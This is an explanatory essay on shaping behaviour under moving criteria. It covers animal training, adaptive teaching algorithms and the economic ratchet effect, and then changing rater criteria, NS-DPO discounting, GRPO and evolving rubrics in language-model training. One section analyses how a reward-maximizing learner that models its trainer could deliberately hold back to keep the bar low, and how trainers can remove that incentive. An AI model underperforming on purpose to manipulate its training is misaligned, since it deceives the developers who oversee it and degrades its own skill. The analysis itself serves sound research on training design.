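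A dog being trained to turn a full circle makes no progress when it goes back to quarter-turns. Epstein (2015) writes in *On the Rediscovery of the Principle of Resurgence* that trainers see such returns constantly and mostly ignore them, because they are watching for new forms. But old behaviours can also combine into something new. Epstein's 1985 paper describes a pigeon that had learned to push a box towards a target and, separately, to peck a metal plate under a clear wall. When the plate was just out of reach, the bird stretched for it and failed, then pushed the box under the wall and against the plate. It had not touched the box in this setting for at least five days. Two more birds later did much the same.

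### How failures undo earlier steps

A behaviour made of several steps can also fall apart. Tong, Murthy and Reddy study this in *Adaptive algorithms for shaping behavior* with a simulated student that has to perform up to $N$ actions in the right order. At level $k$ it earns a reward for getting the first $k$ right, and any mistake ends the attempt without a reward. Its chance of choosing correctly at step $i$ is

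$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(q_i+\varepsilon)}}.$$

The number $\varepsilon$ represents the student's untrained tendency to get a step right. The value $q_i$ starts at zero and rises with learning.

The student learns each step's value partly from the value of the step after it, so reward strengthens the last action first and then the earlier ones. Failure also spreads backwards. Suppose the student has mastered five steps and the trainer adds a sixth. The student does the first five correctly, probably fails the sixth, and gets no reward. The fifth step loses value because it no longer leads to reward, and this then lowers the value of the fourth.

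A simplified version shows how long the damage can last. On every attempt, each step's value moves halfway towards the next step's current value. The student fails at the sixth step three times and then succeeds three times.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| After three failures | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0 |
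| After one success | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| After three successes | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.88 |

The first three steps are still losing value after three successes in a row, because the effect of the failures is only now reaching them. This version assumes the student keeps performing the early steps correctly. In the full model, lowering a step's value also makes the student less likely to perform it correctly, which causes more failures.

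Tong and colleagues first tried a teacher that adds one step whenever the student's recent success rate passes a threshold. This worked while $\varepsilon$ was above about −1.7, which corresponds to an untrained success rate of about 15% per step. Below that, training broke down abruptly, with the student forgetting the earlier steps faster than it learned the new one. If all the options at a step are equally likely, the limit falls between six options (a 17% chance of success) and seven (14%).

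### Teachers that step back

To find out what a better teacher would do, Tong and colleagues built one that simulates possible futures before deciding whether to raise the difficulty level, lower it or leave it unchanged. It can't observe the student's values, untrained tendencies or learning rate, so it keeps many estimates of them and updates these after each set of successes and failures. This near-optimal teacher repeatedly went back to easier levels, especially when the student had started to forget, and moved up again once the student had recovered.

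Planning like this takes a great deal of computation, so the researchers also looked for a simple rule that would work about as well. Their adaptive teacher tracks a running average of the student's success rate, giving more weight to recent attempts, and notes whether it is going up or down:

- If the success rate is high enough, the teacher raises the level.
- If the rate is too low but the student is still improving, the teacher keeps the level the same.
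- If the rate is falling noticeably, the teacher lowers the level.

A common alternative is to lower the level whenever success drops below a fixed threshold. The adaptive teacher responds to the trend instead, so it doesn't lower the level for a student who is doing badly but learning.

With a ten-step sequence, the adaptive teacher did about as well as the planner wherever the planner was practical to run. It clearly beat four earlier methods that give the student whichever task it is improving on fastest. Without further tuning, it trained neural networks to follow a broken scent trail and to find a hidden source from occasional cues. On the scent trail, a network that began with the hardest level never earned a reward in about 1,000 rounds of training. The teacher that only moves to harder levels came fairly close to the adaptive one there, but its student forgot more during training.

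In another version, the teacher could also change the size of its steps. It began by making them smaller, although very small steps waste time because the teacher has to test the student at each one.

All these students were simulated, and their learning rule makes failure spread backwards. Tong and colleagues predict that animals forget in the same pattern, but they have not yet tested this. Trainers do return to easier tasks in practice. In work the researchers cite, experimenters lengthened a virtual corridor for mice over weeks or months, and often had to shorten it again when the animals got confused.

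*Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep* records one such case in detail. The trainer wanted Fauna, a nervous sheep, to accept being brushed. For 24 sessions he alternated between requiring her to stand within 3 metres of him and within 1.5 metres. He then skipped several steps and asked her to eat from his hand, but in two sessions she mostly came within 1.5 metres and then walked away. After that he raised the requirement one step at a time, and by the end Fauna accepted the brush in 29 of 30 trials. The case shows that a trainer with a fixed goal may lower the requirement several times, though with one sheep and no comparison it can't show that doing so was necessary.

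### Searching without forgetting

These studies suggest ways to design a learner for shaping, though none tested one. When a rewarded behaviour stops working, the learner should first try variations close to it. If its attempts follow a bell curve centred on the old behaviour, and the next rewarded behaviour occupies a narrow range some distance away, the learner is most likely to hit that range when the standard deviation equals the distance. For a target 60 degrees beyond the usual turn, the best standard deviation is 60 degrees. The learner doesn't know the distance, so it could widen its variations as the failures continue. If the requirement has always been raised in one direction, the learner should also make more of its attempts in that direction.

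When reward stops, a learner should keep the old behaviour in store while it searches for a new one. In the student that Tong and colleagues simulated, one number determines both what a step seems to be worth and how likely the student is to perform it, so a student that stops expecting reward for a step also loses the step. A learner that stored these separately could stop expecting food for a half-turn but still know how to make one, and could use it as the first part of a bigger turn. Resetting the reward counts after detecting a change would then leave the skill intact. *Shaping robot behavior using principles from instrumental conditioning* (Saksida, Raymond and Touretzky, 1997) used a related principle. It treated shaping as editing an existing sequence of actions, and its robot learned several tasks from the same built-in behaviour.

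The learner also shouldn't take an easier criterion as proof that the trainer has changed the goal. The dog that was learning to stand 80 inches along a wall assumed that the rewarded region never grows. Suppose the trainer had narrowed the region from 40 inches either side of the goal to 20, saw the dog struggling, and went back to 40. Standing at 45 inches would earn food again, and the dog might conclude that the goal had moved to 50. The timing is one clue, since a trainer is more likely to ease the criterion after a run of failures than after steady success. The dog can also test this by standing at 95 inches, which earns food if the trainer has only widened the region around 80, but not if the goal has moved to 50, even with the wider region.

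## When the learner expects success to raise the bar

A trainer who raises the criterion after successes and eases it after failures gives a dog a reason to fail. A dog that understood this could sit still until the trainer asked for less, then collect easy food. The same objection applies to giving a learner an accurate model of a shaping trainer, since a learner that aims to maximize reward can use the model to work out when to hold back.

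### When restraint pays

Suppose food is worth 10 points to the dog, a half-turn takes 6 points of effort and a full circle takes 9. The dog makes at most one attempt per session. The trainer sets one criterion for today's session and another for the next two sessions, after which training ends.

Today a half-turn earns food. If the dog makes one, it gains 4 points, but the trainer then requires a full circle in the two later sessions, which gains the dog only 1 point per session. If the dog sits still, it gains nothing today, but the trainer keeps asking for a half-turn, and the dog gains 4 points in each later session. Let $\delta$ be the discount factor, here the value of a point in either later session as a fraction of a point today. The dog gets $4 + 2\delta$ if it makes the half-turn today and $8\delta$ if it sits still, so sitting still is better when $\delta$ is above two thirds.

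More generally, let a success be worth $u$ under the present criterion and $u'$ under the raised one, with $n$ sessions still to come. Restraint pays if

$$\delta > \frac{u}{n(u-u')}.$$

With one later session the threshold is 4/3, so even a perfectly patient dog should try. With ten it is 0.13, and all but a very impatient dog should sit still. The size of the step matters too. If the trainer's next demand is a three-quarter turn that costs 7 points, the threshold with two later sessions is 2, and holding back never pays. (A long series of small steps could still add up to a reason for restraint, which a model with two periods can't show.)

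The dog gives up even less by holding back if it still earns today's food. If a trainer raises the criterion only after seeing turns well beyond a half-circle, a dog that always stops at exactly half will keep earning food and never face a higher criterion.

Economists call this the ratchet effect, after a tool that turns in only one direction. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, analysed it in planned economies, where planners almost everywhere based a factory's future targets on its current output. A manager had to weigh a bonus this year against a harder target next year. Workers paid by the piece face the same choice. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2010), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, quote a 1931 book in which an employee of an American tyre factory describes how management cut the piece rate after workers raised their earnings to $12 a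 day. The workers then took care not to earn more than $7.

Weitzman assumed that the planner follows a known rule for revising targets. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, thought it more realistic that the planner makes no promises and sets each new scheme after seeing the latest output. In their model, only the firm knows how productive it is. A productive firm earns more if the planner thinks it is probably unproductive, so it has a reason to hide its productivity by producing less. A percentile schedule resembles Weitzman's case because its rule is fixed. A trainer who raises the criterion after judging by eye what the dog can do is closer to the planner in the 1983 model.

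### People who hold back

Charness and colleagues tested the effect on students in France, who played firms and workers. Each firm rented out a food stand, and the worker who ran it kept the takings. A third of the workers were talented, and a computer played the rest. The rent was low in the first stage. The firm then saw the worker's output but not their talent, and chose a low or high rent for a second stage that counted twice as much.

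| Talented worker's output in the first stage | Points in the first stage | Points in the second stage, if the firm raises the rent only after high output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 35 | 34 | 69 |
| Low | 22.5 | 70 | 92.5 |

Holding back costs 12.5 points at first and gains 36 later, so it pays for anyone whose discount factor is above 0.35.

Talented workers chose high output 93% of the time when the game had only one stage, but 38% of the time when a second stage was to follow. Firms raised the rent after 92% of high outputs and 12% of low ones. At those rates, holding back was worth about 88 points and full effort about 72. Of the 14 talented workers in the two-stage game, nine rarely chose high output and four always did, apparently without seeing the problem.

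Competition nearly removed the effect. With two firms for every worker, talented workers always chose high output. The firms raised the rent after only 30% of high outputs, since the worker could go elsewhere. A trainer in their position would have little influence over the learner. With two workers for every firm, firms raised the rent after 94% of high outputs, yet talented workers still chose high output 88% of the time. They could not count on the firm hiring them again, so they had less reason to protect a good deal in the second stage. A trainer might copy this by handing the learner to someone new between stages, but the new trainer would have to start without the learner's record.

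Cardella and Depew (2016), in *Testing for the Ratchet Effect*, gave people real work instead of a choice between two numbers. Participants stuffed fundraising letters into envelopes for two ten-minute periods, and everyone earned 20 cents per envelope in the first. Some groups knew that high output could halve their rate in the second.

| Rate in the second period | Average envelopes in the first period | Share of people who filled 29 or fewer |
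|---|---|---|
| 20 cents for everyone | 34.6 | 24% |
| 10 cents for each person who had filled more than 29 | 29.4 | 71% |
| 10 cents for all seven people in a group if at least four had filled more than 29 | 33.5 | 29% |
| The same group rule, after a three-minute discussion | 31.7 | 53% |

People whose pay depended on their own output held back. At the average speeds of the fixed-rate group, stopping at 29 would earn about $14.70 over both periods, compared with $11.40 for working at full speed. Under the group rule, each person could leave it to others to hold back, and output returned almost to normal until people could talk. A trainer with many learners could similarly base one criterion on the whole group's performance, but it would be too hard for some learners and too easy for others, which defeats much of the purpose of shaping.

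Cardella and Depew also found that people who held back were less productive in the second period, probably because they had practised less. When the rate was fixed, average output rose from 34.6 to 44.7 between periods. A learner that holds back during shaping may therefore end up less skilled than if it had tried its hardest.

In both experiments, the link between high output and worse terms was easy to see. When it is less obvious, people may not hold back. Charness and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Chaudhuri in which most participants revealed their ability even when an informed employer could use it against them, perhaps because the game was complicated. Evidence from real workplaces is hard to interpret because researchers seldom know what people could have produced. *The Ratchet Effect*, a study of senior managers based on nine annual surveys, uses a model to show that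 earlier statistical tests can indicate a ratchet effect where none exists.

### Walking goals that follow the walker

Under a percentile schedule, holding back earns no extra food if no two responses tie, even though the criterion comes directly from the learner's own record. Suppose the dog must beat the median of its last 19 turns and makes one turn bigger than all of them. This raises that turn's chance of earning food from 50% to 100%, a gain of half a reward. The turn then stays in the record for the next 19 attempts and lowers the chance of food on each from 50% to 9/19, or about 47.4%. The total loss is 19 × 2.63%, or half a reward. A deliberately bad turn has the opposite effects, which also cancel, so holding back can save the dog only time and effort.

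*The moderating impact of neighborhood walkability on mHealth interventions* (McEntee, Hurley and colleagues, 2023) describes the WalkIT Arizona trial, in which 512 inactive adults wore activity monitors for a year. Half of the participants had a fixed goal of 30 minutes of moderate or vigorous activity on at least five days a week. The others had an adaptive goal, which was the sixth-lowest of their last nine daily totals. If those totals were 5, 7, 9, 9, 11, 14, 15, 17 and 20 minutes, the next goal was 14. Half of each group earned a dollar each day they met the goal, while the rest received larger payments every two months for taking part.

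Participants only had to match their adaptive goal. Someone who walked exactly five minutes a day would have had a five-minute goal within about a week, and could then have earned a dollar every day. The researchers had told these participants that their goals would go up or down with their recent activity, so they could have worked this out.

The results show little sign that people with adaptive goals held back to keep those goals from rising. *Adaptive Goals and Reinforcement Timing to Increase Physical Activity in Adults* (2022) reports that the odds of being active at all on a given day rose by a factor of 2.34 with adaptive goals and 1.66 with fixed ones. On days when people were active, those with immediate payment gained 16.5 minutes of activity and those with delayed payment gained 9.9. Marc Adams, who led the trial, said in ASU News' *Study finds adaptability, rewards help increase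 physical activity* (2022) that adaptive goals with immediate payment worked best. But people in that group gained 16.5 minutes, the same as the average for everyone with immediate payment, so those with fixed goals and immediate payment must have gained about as much.

An earlier trial, *Adaptive goal setting and financial incentives* (Adams, Hurley and colleagues, 2017), had a less favourable result. It followed 96 people for four months and counted their steps. Among those who earned money for meeting goals, people with a fixed goal of 10,000 steps added an average of 3,333 steps a day, while those with adaptive goals added 2,192. The ratchet effect would predict this gap, but it could also arise because adaptive goals start lower. Across both payment schemes, the gains shrank by about 18 steps each day with fixed goals and 8 with adaptive ones, so by the last day the adaptive group was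 about 1,000 steps ahead. If people had been learning to keep their goals low, the adaptive group should have fallen behind over time.

Neither trial tested whether participants deliberately held back, and a dollar a day is a weak temptation to do so for people who signed up to become more active. They wanted the exercise as well as the money, whereas the envelope-stuffers had much less reason to care about the task itself.

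### Rats that don't hold back

The 30 rats that Galbicka and colleagues trained to make longer runs of lever presses had no such interest in the task. Short runs got them food most quickly and easily, yet all but one rat gave them up. One rat that was slow to change had been getting food at a high and steady rate, which fell by almost two thirds once its runs lengthened.

The only rat to return to short runs first reached about 12 presses per run within ten sessions. Its rate of food fell sharply, and its runs shortened over the next 15 sessions, lengthened again for about ten, and then shortened almost to where they had started. The rat could have learned that success led to less food, but with only one animal, the pattern could just as easily have another cause.

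Galbicka and colleagues conclude that theories based only on overall rates of reward can't explain these results, because they all predict short runs throughout. They argue that such overall relations "should not be considered fundamental in the control of behavior" and probably arise from many local ones, such as the higher chance of food for a slightly longer run on the current trial. They accept that changes in the overall rate also affect behaviour, and call for models that account for both. They add that more than 100 rats had by then learned under schedules like this one, with similar results.

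They are less sure how to describe what the rats did. A rat that follows the immediate odds and does worse overall seems to lack self-control. But to make a longer run, it also has to delay pressing the right lever, which ends the trial and may bring food, and that delay looks like self-control.

The rats' loss was also smaller than it sounds. Sessions ended after 100 trials or 30 minutes, whichever came first. About a third of trials brought food whether runs were short or long, so a rat that completed its 100 trials got roughly 33 pellets either way, and long runs only took more time and presses. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against the idea that rats maximize food per minute or per press, but weaker evidence against the idea that they maximize total food per session. It also doesn't show that the rats foresaw the rising criterion and kept making long runs anyway, since they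 may never have connected a long run now with a harder requirement later.

### Removing the temptation

A trainer can remove the learner's reason to hold back by committing to the criterion in advance. If the dog will need a full circle from the second session onwards whatever it does today, it gets $4 + 2\delta$ by trying and only $2\delta$ by sitting still. But the trainer can then no longer adjust the timetable to the learner, as in the programme that requires more of a smoker the day after a relapse. Rewarding only the final behaviour from the start also works, but it abandons shaping, and a beginner may never earn anything.

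The commitment also has to be believable. Laffont and Tirole (1988) point out that contracts are costly to write and that the parties often can't foresee what will happen, so someone usually keeps the freedom to revise the terms. Cardella and Depew note that an employer who has promised not to cut a rate can reclassify the job and set a new rate.

A trainer who can't commit can offer a larger reward at the start. In the dog's case, with $\delta = 1$, holding back is worth 8 points and trying is worth 6, so today's food has to be worth more than 12 points instead of 10. With ten later sessions, it would have to be worth more than 36. Similarly, Freixas and colleagues find that a planner may have to offer a first-period scheme that would be wasteful if there were no second period.

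Paying for improvement is another option. Suppose the trainer pays the dog for the increase in the size of its turn, $x_t - x_{t-1}$, and charges it for any decrease. Over $T$ attempts everything in between cancels, and the total is

$$x_T - x_0.$$

A smaller turn today reduces today's reward and increases tomorrow's by the same amount, so the dog can't gain reward by holding back. It can still save effort by idling until the last session and getting the whole reward then. If the trainer rewards increases but doesn't penalize decreases, the dog can alternate between quarter-turns and half-turns and be rewarded for the same 90 degrees of improvement again and again. Rewarding only personal bests prevents this, but the rewards stop once the dog has mastered the circle, and the behavior may then fade through extinction.

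These remedies all change what the trainer does. A designer who can choose the learner can also make it treat feedback as information about a goal, as in the experiments on reward as communication. Such a learner has no use for easy rewards. It could keep the criterion low by sitting still, but it would learn almost nothing about what the trainer wants, whereas it might learn something from a bigger turn. The trainer can go on adjusting the criterion to the learner's progress, which makes this the most attractive remedy for shaping. But the learner depends on its model of the trainer, and if the model is wrong, it may work hard towards a goal that nobody has. It also needs a reason to pursue the goal it infers, and a designer can't simply give one to a dog, or to a program already trained to collect reward.

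A simpler version is a learner that ignores future rewards. With $\delta = 0$, it holds back only if doing so loses no reward today. TAMER works this way, and the rats behaved much as if they did too. But such a learner can't work towards a distant reward unless the trainer also approves of the steps on the way.

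## Moving criteria in the training of language models

Developers of language models also change their criteria, and unlike dog trainers, they can write the new criterion down. But usually they give it to the human raters, and the model learns only from the raters' choices.

### Where developers move the criterion

OpenAI changed its criteria for judging answers while developing InstructGPT, an early model that followed users' instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how about 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which gave the reward model 6 to 36 comparisons. The researchers revised the contractors' instructions as they worked out what they wanted to measure. For example, they stopped asking whether an answer was "potentially harmful", because this required too much speculation, and asked narrower questions,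 such as whether it contained violent content.

The researchers also changed the order of priorities between InstructGPT's training and its final evaluation. They told contractors to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness for the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first for the evaluation, "since this is what we really care about".

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) cites this project as a case in which raters act as an extension of the designers. The researchers wrote the instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room, and preferred contractors who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. When such a team revises its instructions, the trainer has changed the criterion, even if no rater's taste has changed. Labels can also shift when the goal stays the same. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that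 changing the interface or the raters' training systematically changed the preferences they expressed.

New rounds of data collection raise the standard less visibly. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained Llama 3 in six rounds, and raters in each round compared answers from newly trained models. As the models improved, an answer had to beat better alternatives to win. Meta trained each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, but used only the latest batches for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

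More recent changes to raters' instructions are hard to document. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, points out that outsiders can read OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, but can't see how it translates into data collection.

### A raised pass mark and a changed ranking

Suppose a model writes four answers of quality 1, 2, 3 and 4, and raters pass any answer of quality 2 or more. If the developer then raises the pass mark to 3, the answer of quality 2 fails, and its new label conflicts with its old one. But raters would still prefer the better answer in each of the six possible pairs, so these comparisons give the same results under both pass marks.

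Pooling the pass/fail labels does little harm if raters judge every answer equally often in both periods. The second answer then passes half the time, so it still ranks below the third and fourth. But if the model wrote mostly weak answers early on, the second answer's old passes can outweigh its recent failures, as the dog's early rewards for half-turns did.

A learner can avoid this by comparing labels only within each period. Under the old pass mark, the labels show that the first answer is worse than the other three. Under the new one, they show that the first two are worse than the last two. Together, the two sets of labels settle five of the six comparisons without contradiction, leaving only the third and fourth answers tied.

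The earlier formula for comparisons, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model, depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, $r_1$ and $r_2$:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}.$$

If each answer's score is its quality, the formula predicts that a rater will prefer the third answer to the second 73% of the time, and the fourth to the first 95% of the time. If raters measure every answer against a pass mark $c$, the scores become $r_1 - c$ and $r_2 - c$, and $c$ cancels when the formula subtracts one from the other, so raising the pass mark doesn't change the predictions.

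For the same reason, comparisons can't show where the pass mark is. InstructGPT's developers therefore set the zero point themselves, so that the contractors' own sample answers scored zero on average. A model can learn from comparisons to prefer a better answer, but a developer who wants it to decline when no answer is good enough still has to supply a pass mark.

Comparisons conflict when the ranking changes. Suppose a user asks something dangerous, and raters score answers from 1 to 4 for helpfulness and for harmlessness. A detailed reply scores 4 and 1, while a refusal with a safe suggestion scores 2 and 4. If helpfulness counts for 70% of the total, the detailed reply wins by 3.1 to 2.6. If it counts for only 30%, the refusal wins by 3.4 to 1.9. But a useless and harmful reply that scores 1 and 1 loses to both under either weighting. So even a change of priorities like InstructGPT's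 leaves many old comparisons true.

### Discounting old comparisons

If people's preferences have changed, a learner can give older comparisons less weight. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) do this in *Right Now, Wrong Then* with a method called non-stationary direct preference optimization (NS-DPO). They note that ordinary methods treat a changed preference as noise in the labels. A stationary learner makes the same mistake when a trainer raises the criterion.

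Like ordinary DPO, NS-DPO scores an answer $a$ to a prompt $x$ by how much more likely it has become under the model in training, $\pi$, than under a fixed reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$r(x,a) = \tau \ln \frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)}.$$

The constant $\tau$ controls how strongly training holds the model to the reference. Putting these scores into the Bradley–Terry formula gives $P_i$, the probability of the choice that the rater made in comparison $i$. Ordinary DPO adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. NS-DPO does the same but minimizes a weighted loss:

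$$L = -\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1} \ln P_i.$$

Here $t_i$ is when the rater made the choice, $T$ is the present, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a comparison from the latest time step has a weight of 1, one from 14 steps earlier about half that, and one from 50 steps earlier about 0.08. With $\gamma = 1$, the method is ordinary DPO.

Son and colleagues tested NS-DPO on Llama 2, an older Meta model, using preferences that they simulated changing over 100 time steps. In one test, opinions on global issues moved gradually from those of Americans to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians. NS-DPO predicted the final preferences more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for methods that ignored time. When preferences moved gradually from helpfulness to safety, NS-DPO beat ordinary DPO by more than ten percentage points.

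In another test, they labelled the early comparisons with one automated judge and the later ones with another, and varied how many comparisons the judges disagreed on. When the judges disagreed on most comparisons and the switch came late, NS-DPO outperformed ordinary DPO by up to about 20 points. When they disagreed on 70% or fewer, the two methods did about equally well. Raising a pass mark reverses no comparisons, so it is very unlike the conditions in which discounting helped.

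The theory behind the method leads to the same conclusion. Son and colleagues derive the discount

$$\gamma = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{B}{dT}},$$

where $B$ limits how much the preferences change in total and $d$ is the number of parameters that describe them. The more the preferences change, the faster the learner should forget. If only the pass mark has changed, the preferences behind the comparisons are the same as before, so $B = 0$ and $\gamma = 1$. The formula then recommends no discounting.

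Discounting older comparisons wastes evidence if they are still true. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and 100 equally large batches, a weighted average is about as precise as an ordinary average of 39 batches, so its random error is about 60% larger. Son and colleagues found that NS-DPO matched ordinary DPO when preferences never changed, but they had assigned the comparisons to time steps at random, so the recent data covered the same range of answers as the old data. During shaping, by contrast, the model improves, and the early comparisons may be the only evidence that an answer of quality 2 is better than one of quality 1.

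It makes sense, then, that Meta treated old data differently for the reward model and for DPO when training Llama 3. A reward model has to score weak answers as well as strong ones, so it benefits from both old and new comparisons. DPO changes the language model directly, so it benefits more from recent comparisons, which are more likely to involve the kinds of answer the model now writes.

Later work applies time weighting to other problems. *Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) weights the turns of a single conversation differently, so that a model responds to a user's updated request. *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (2025) estimates how often a model in training will solve a given problem. On a number puzzle, the estimates were worse when the method never discounted old results and when it used only current ones. The researchers turned discounting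 off for mathematics problems, where success rates changed more slowly. Discounting suits this problem better than it suits a raised pass mark, because a model's success rate does change as it learns.

Training usually penalizes the model for moving too far from a reference model. *Controllable AI* (2026) points out that the penalty limits how far an outdated reward can lead the model astray but does not correct the reward.

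### When the newest labels look inconsistent

Unlike discounting, which removes old judgments, a filter for inconsistent labels can remove new ones. Suppose raters passed the second answer 40 times before the pass mark rose and have failed it ten times since. A filter that deletes minority labels will delete all ten failures, which are the only labels that reflect the current criterion.

Filtering out inconsistent raters can make the data worse when the instructions change. Suppose new instructions rule out an answer that was acceptable the month before. A rater who follows them passes the answer in the first month and fails it in the second, so the filter may remove that rater. It keeps a rater who never read the new instructions and passed the answer both times, because those ratings look consistent.

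In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) show how much such filters can change the results. In two datasets, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. They argue that many of the removed answers never expressed a real preference. They did not test whether their filter removed newer judgments more often than older ones, so the danger it poses when trainers change their criteria is still hypothetical.

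Developers could avoid the problem by checking each rater's consistency only within one version of the instructions. They also need to update the calibration tasks that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends for catching raters whose standards drift. If the answer key still reflects the old pass mark, raters who carefully apply the new one will fail.

Disagreement alone is a poor sign that the criterion has changed. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons. In the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, models' error rate in predicting choices was 5–16% higher for people who had changed both their answers and their apparent way of deciding than for consistent participants. That error rate grew over time, but the figures don't show which changes people had thought through.

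### When every answer gets the same score

Many developers now have a model write several answers to the same prompt and score each one relative to the others. The best-known method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from 2024. If the answers have rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the score for answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. The average reward estimates how well the model currently does on the prompt, so the score is a rough version of the advantage. The table shows the scores for the four answers from before, with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing.

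| Pass mark | Quality 1 | Quality 2 | Quality 3 | Quality 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1.73 | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.58 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| 4 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the pass mark rises from 2 to 3, the score for the second answer changes from positive to negative. As with COACH, the old score causes no contradiction. But if the pass mark rises to 5, above all four answers, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt, just as it would if all four passed.

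*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that with pass/fail rewards, the size of the update is proportional to the standard deviation of the rewards. If $k$ of $G$ answers pass, this is

$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}.$$

With eight answers, the standard deviation of the pass/fail rewards is 0.5 if four pass, 0.33 if one passes, and zero if none do. The model therefore learns the most per prompt when half of the answers meet the pass mark. A percentile schedule with $w = 0.5$ would keep the pass mark at that level automatically.

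If each answer passes with probability $p$, the chance that all $G$ answers get the same reward is $p^G + (1-p)^G$. Raising the pass mark can quickly leave most groups with nothing to teach:

| Chance that an answer passes | Groups of four with equal rewards | Groups of eight with equal rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 66% | 43% |
| 1% | 96% | 92% |

In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on school mathematics problems, scoring its answers in groups of four. In one run, all four answers received the same reward in 69% of the logged groups, mostly because all were wrong. After 200 training steps, the model's average accuracy over seven runs had risen only from 25.5% to 28.4%.

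Scoring every correct answer +1 and every wrong answer −1, regardless of the rest of the group, raised accuracy to 73.8%. When all four answers are wrong, this rule makes each of them less likely, which shifts probability to answers the model hasn't tried. This resembles the wider variation that animals show in extinction. With groups of eight, the usual scoring reached 81.7% and the fixed scores 85.8%, so larger groups solved most of the problem.

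The method mainly made the model more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. In a separate check, the fixed scores raised the chance of a correct answer on a single try by about 12 percentage points, but raised the chance of at least one correct answer in 100 tries by only about 2. The method's gains therefore don't show that a model can reach a criterion far above anything it can already do.

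Equal scores leave the language model mostly as it was, so they do less immediate damage than the failures in Tong and colleagues' simulation, which could make students forget earlier steps. But if training also penalises the model for moving away from a reference model, that penalty becomes the main influence. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) demonstrates this with 190 mathematics problems that a small model had either always or never solved in 512 tries. A model that has already improved could therefore slip back towards its starting point while it fails to meet a new criterion.

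The same problem can arise in safety training when every answer to a prompt is unsafe, because GRPO then has no safer answer to favour. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that a model learned nothing from GRPO with 30 prompts, but that the method worked with 1,000. A likely reason is that few of the 30 prompts produced both good and bad answers, though the researchers did not record how often all the answers to a prompt received the same reward.

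*EP-GRPO* (2026) lists several remedies, including sampling again until a group contains both passes and failures, and predicting which prompts to skip. These save computing time, but they can keep the model from training on the prompts where it cannot yet meet the new criterion. Partial credit would help more. If raters gave the four answers their quality scores instead of failing them all, the model could still learn which one came closest.

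### Rubrics that change with the model

Rubrics allow partial credit by dividing quality into a list of written criteria. A second language model, the judge, scores each answer against the list, and the total is the reward. As the model in training improves, all of its answers may meet some of the criteria, and those criteria then no longer separate better answers from worse ones. Several recent methods therefore introduce new criteria.

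In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write long research reports with citations. For most questions, a language model searched the web and wrote initial criteria, which applied throughout training. At each step, this language model also compared the latest reports and proposed more criteria. The system dropped any new criterion on which all the reports scored the same and kept those on which scores varied most. New criteria could reward strengths or penalize bad habits, such as copying whole passages to make the citations look accurate.

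The full training raised the average score from 53.9 to 65.6. Training with the initial criteria alone gave average scores up to two points lower, and the gap widened over time. Changing the criteria therefore had a modest benefit, and most of the improvement probably came from having good criteria at all.

In *RARE*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) changed the criteria more selectively. They trained a small model to write video scripts, generating eight for each request. A criterion could be replaced only if all eight scripts fully met it, and the judge then rescored the same scripts on the new criterion before the model learned from them. They kept criteria that every script failed, because these might describe something the model still had to learn.

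In one example, all eight scripts contained the elements the user had asked for. A new criterion then required the ending to explain the earlier clues. One script kept full marks, but another got none because it described its ghost as a fear of failure and left the supernatural events unexplained. Across 3,336 updates, the new criteria distinguished between previously tied scripts 78% of the time.

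| Training | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None on this task | 63.7 |
| Fixed criteria for each request | 72.0 |
| New criteria describe a desired quality | 74.0 |
| New criteria of both kinds | 74.6 |
| New criteria target an observed flaw | 75.8 |

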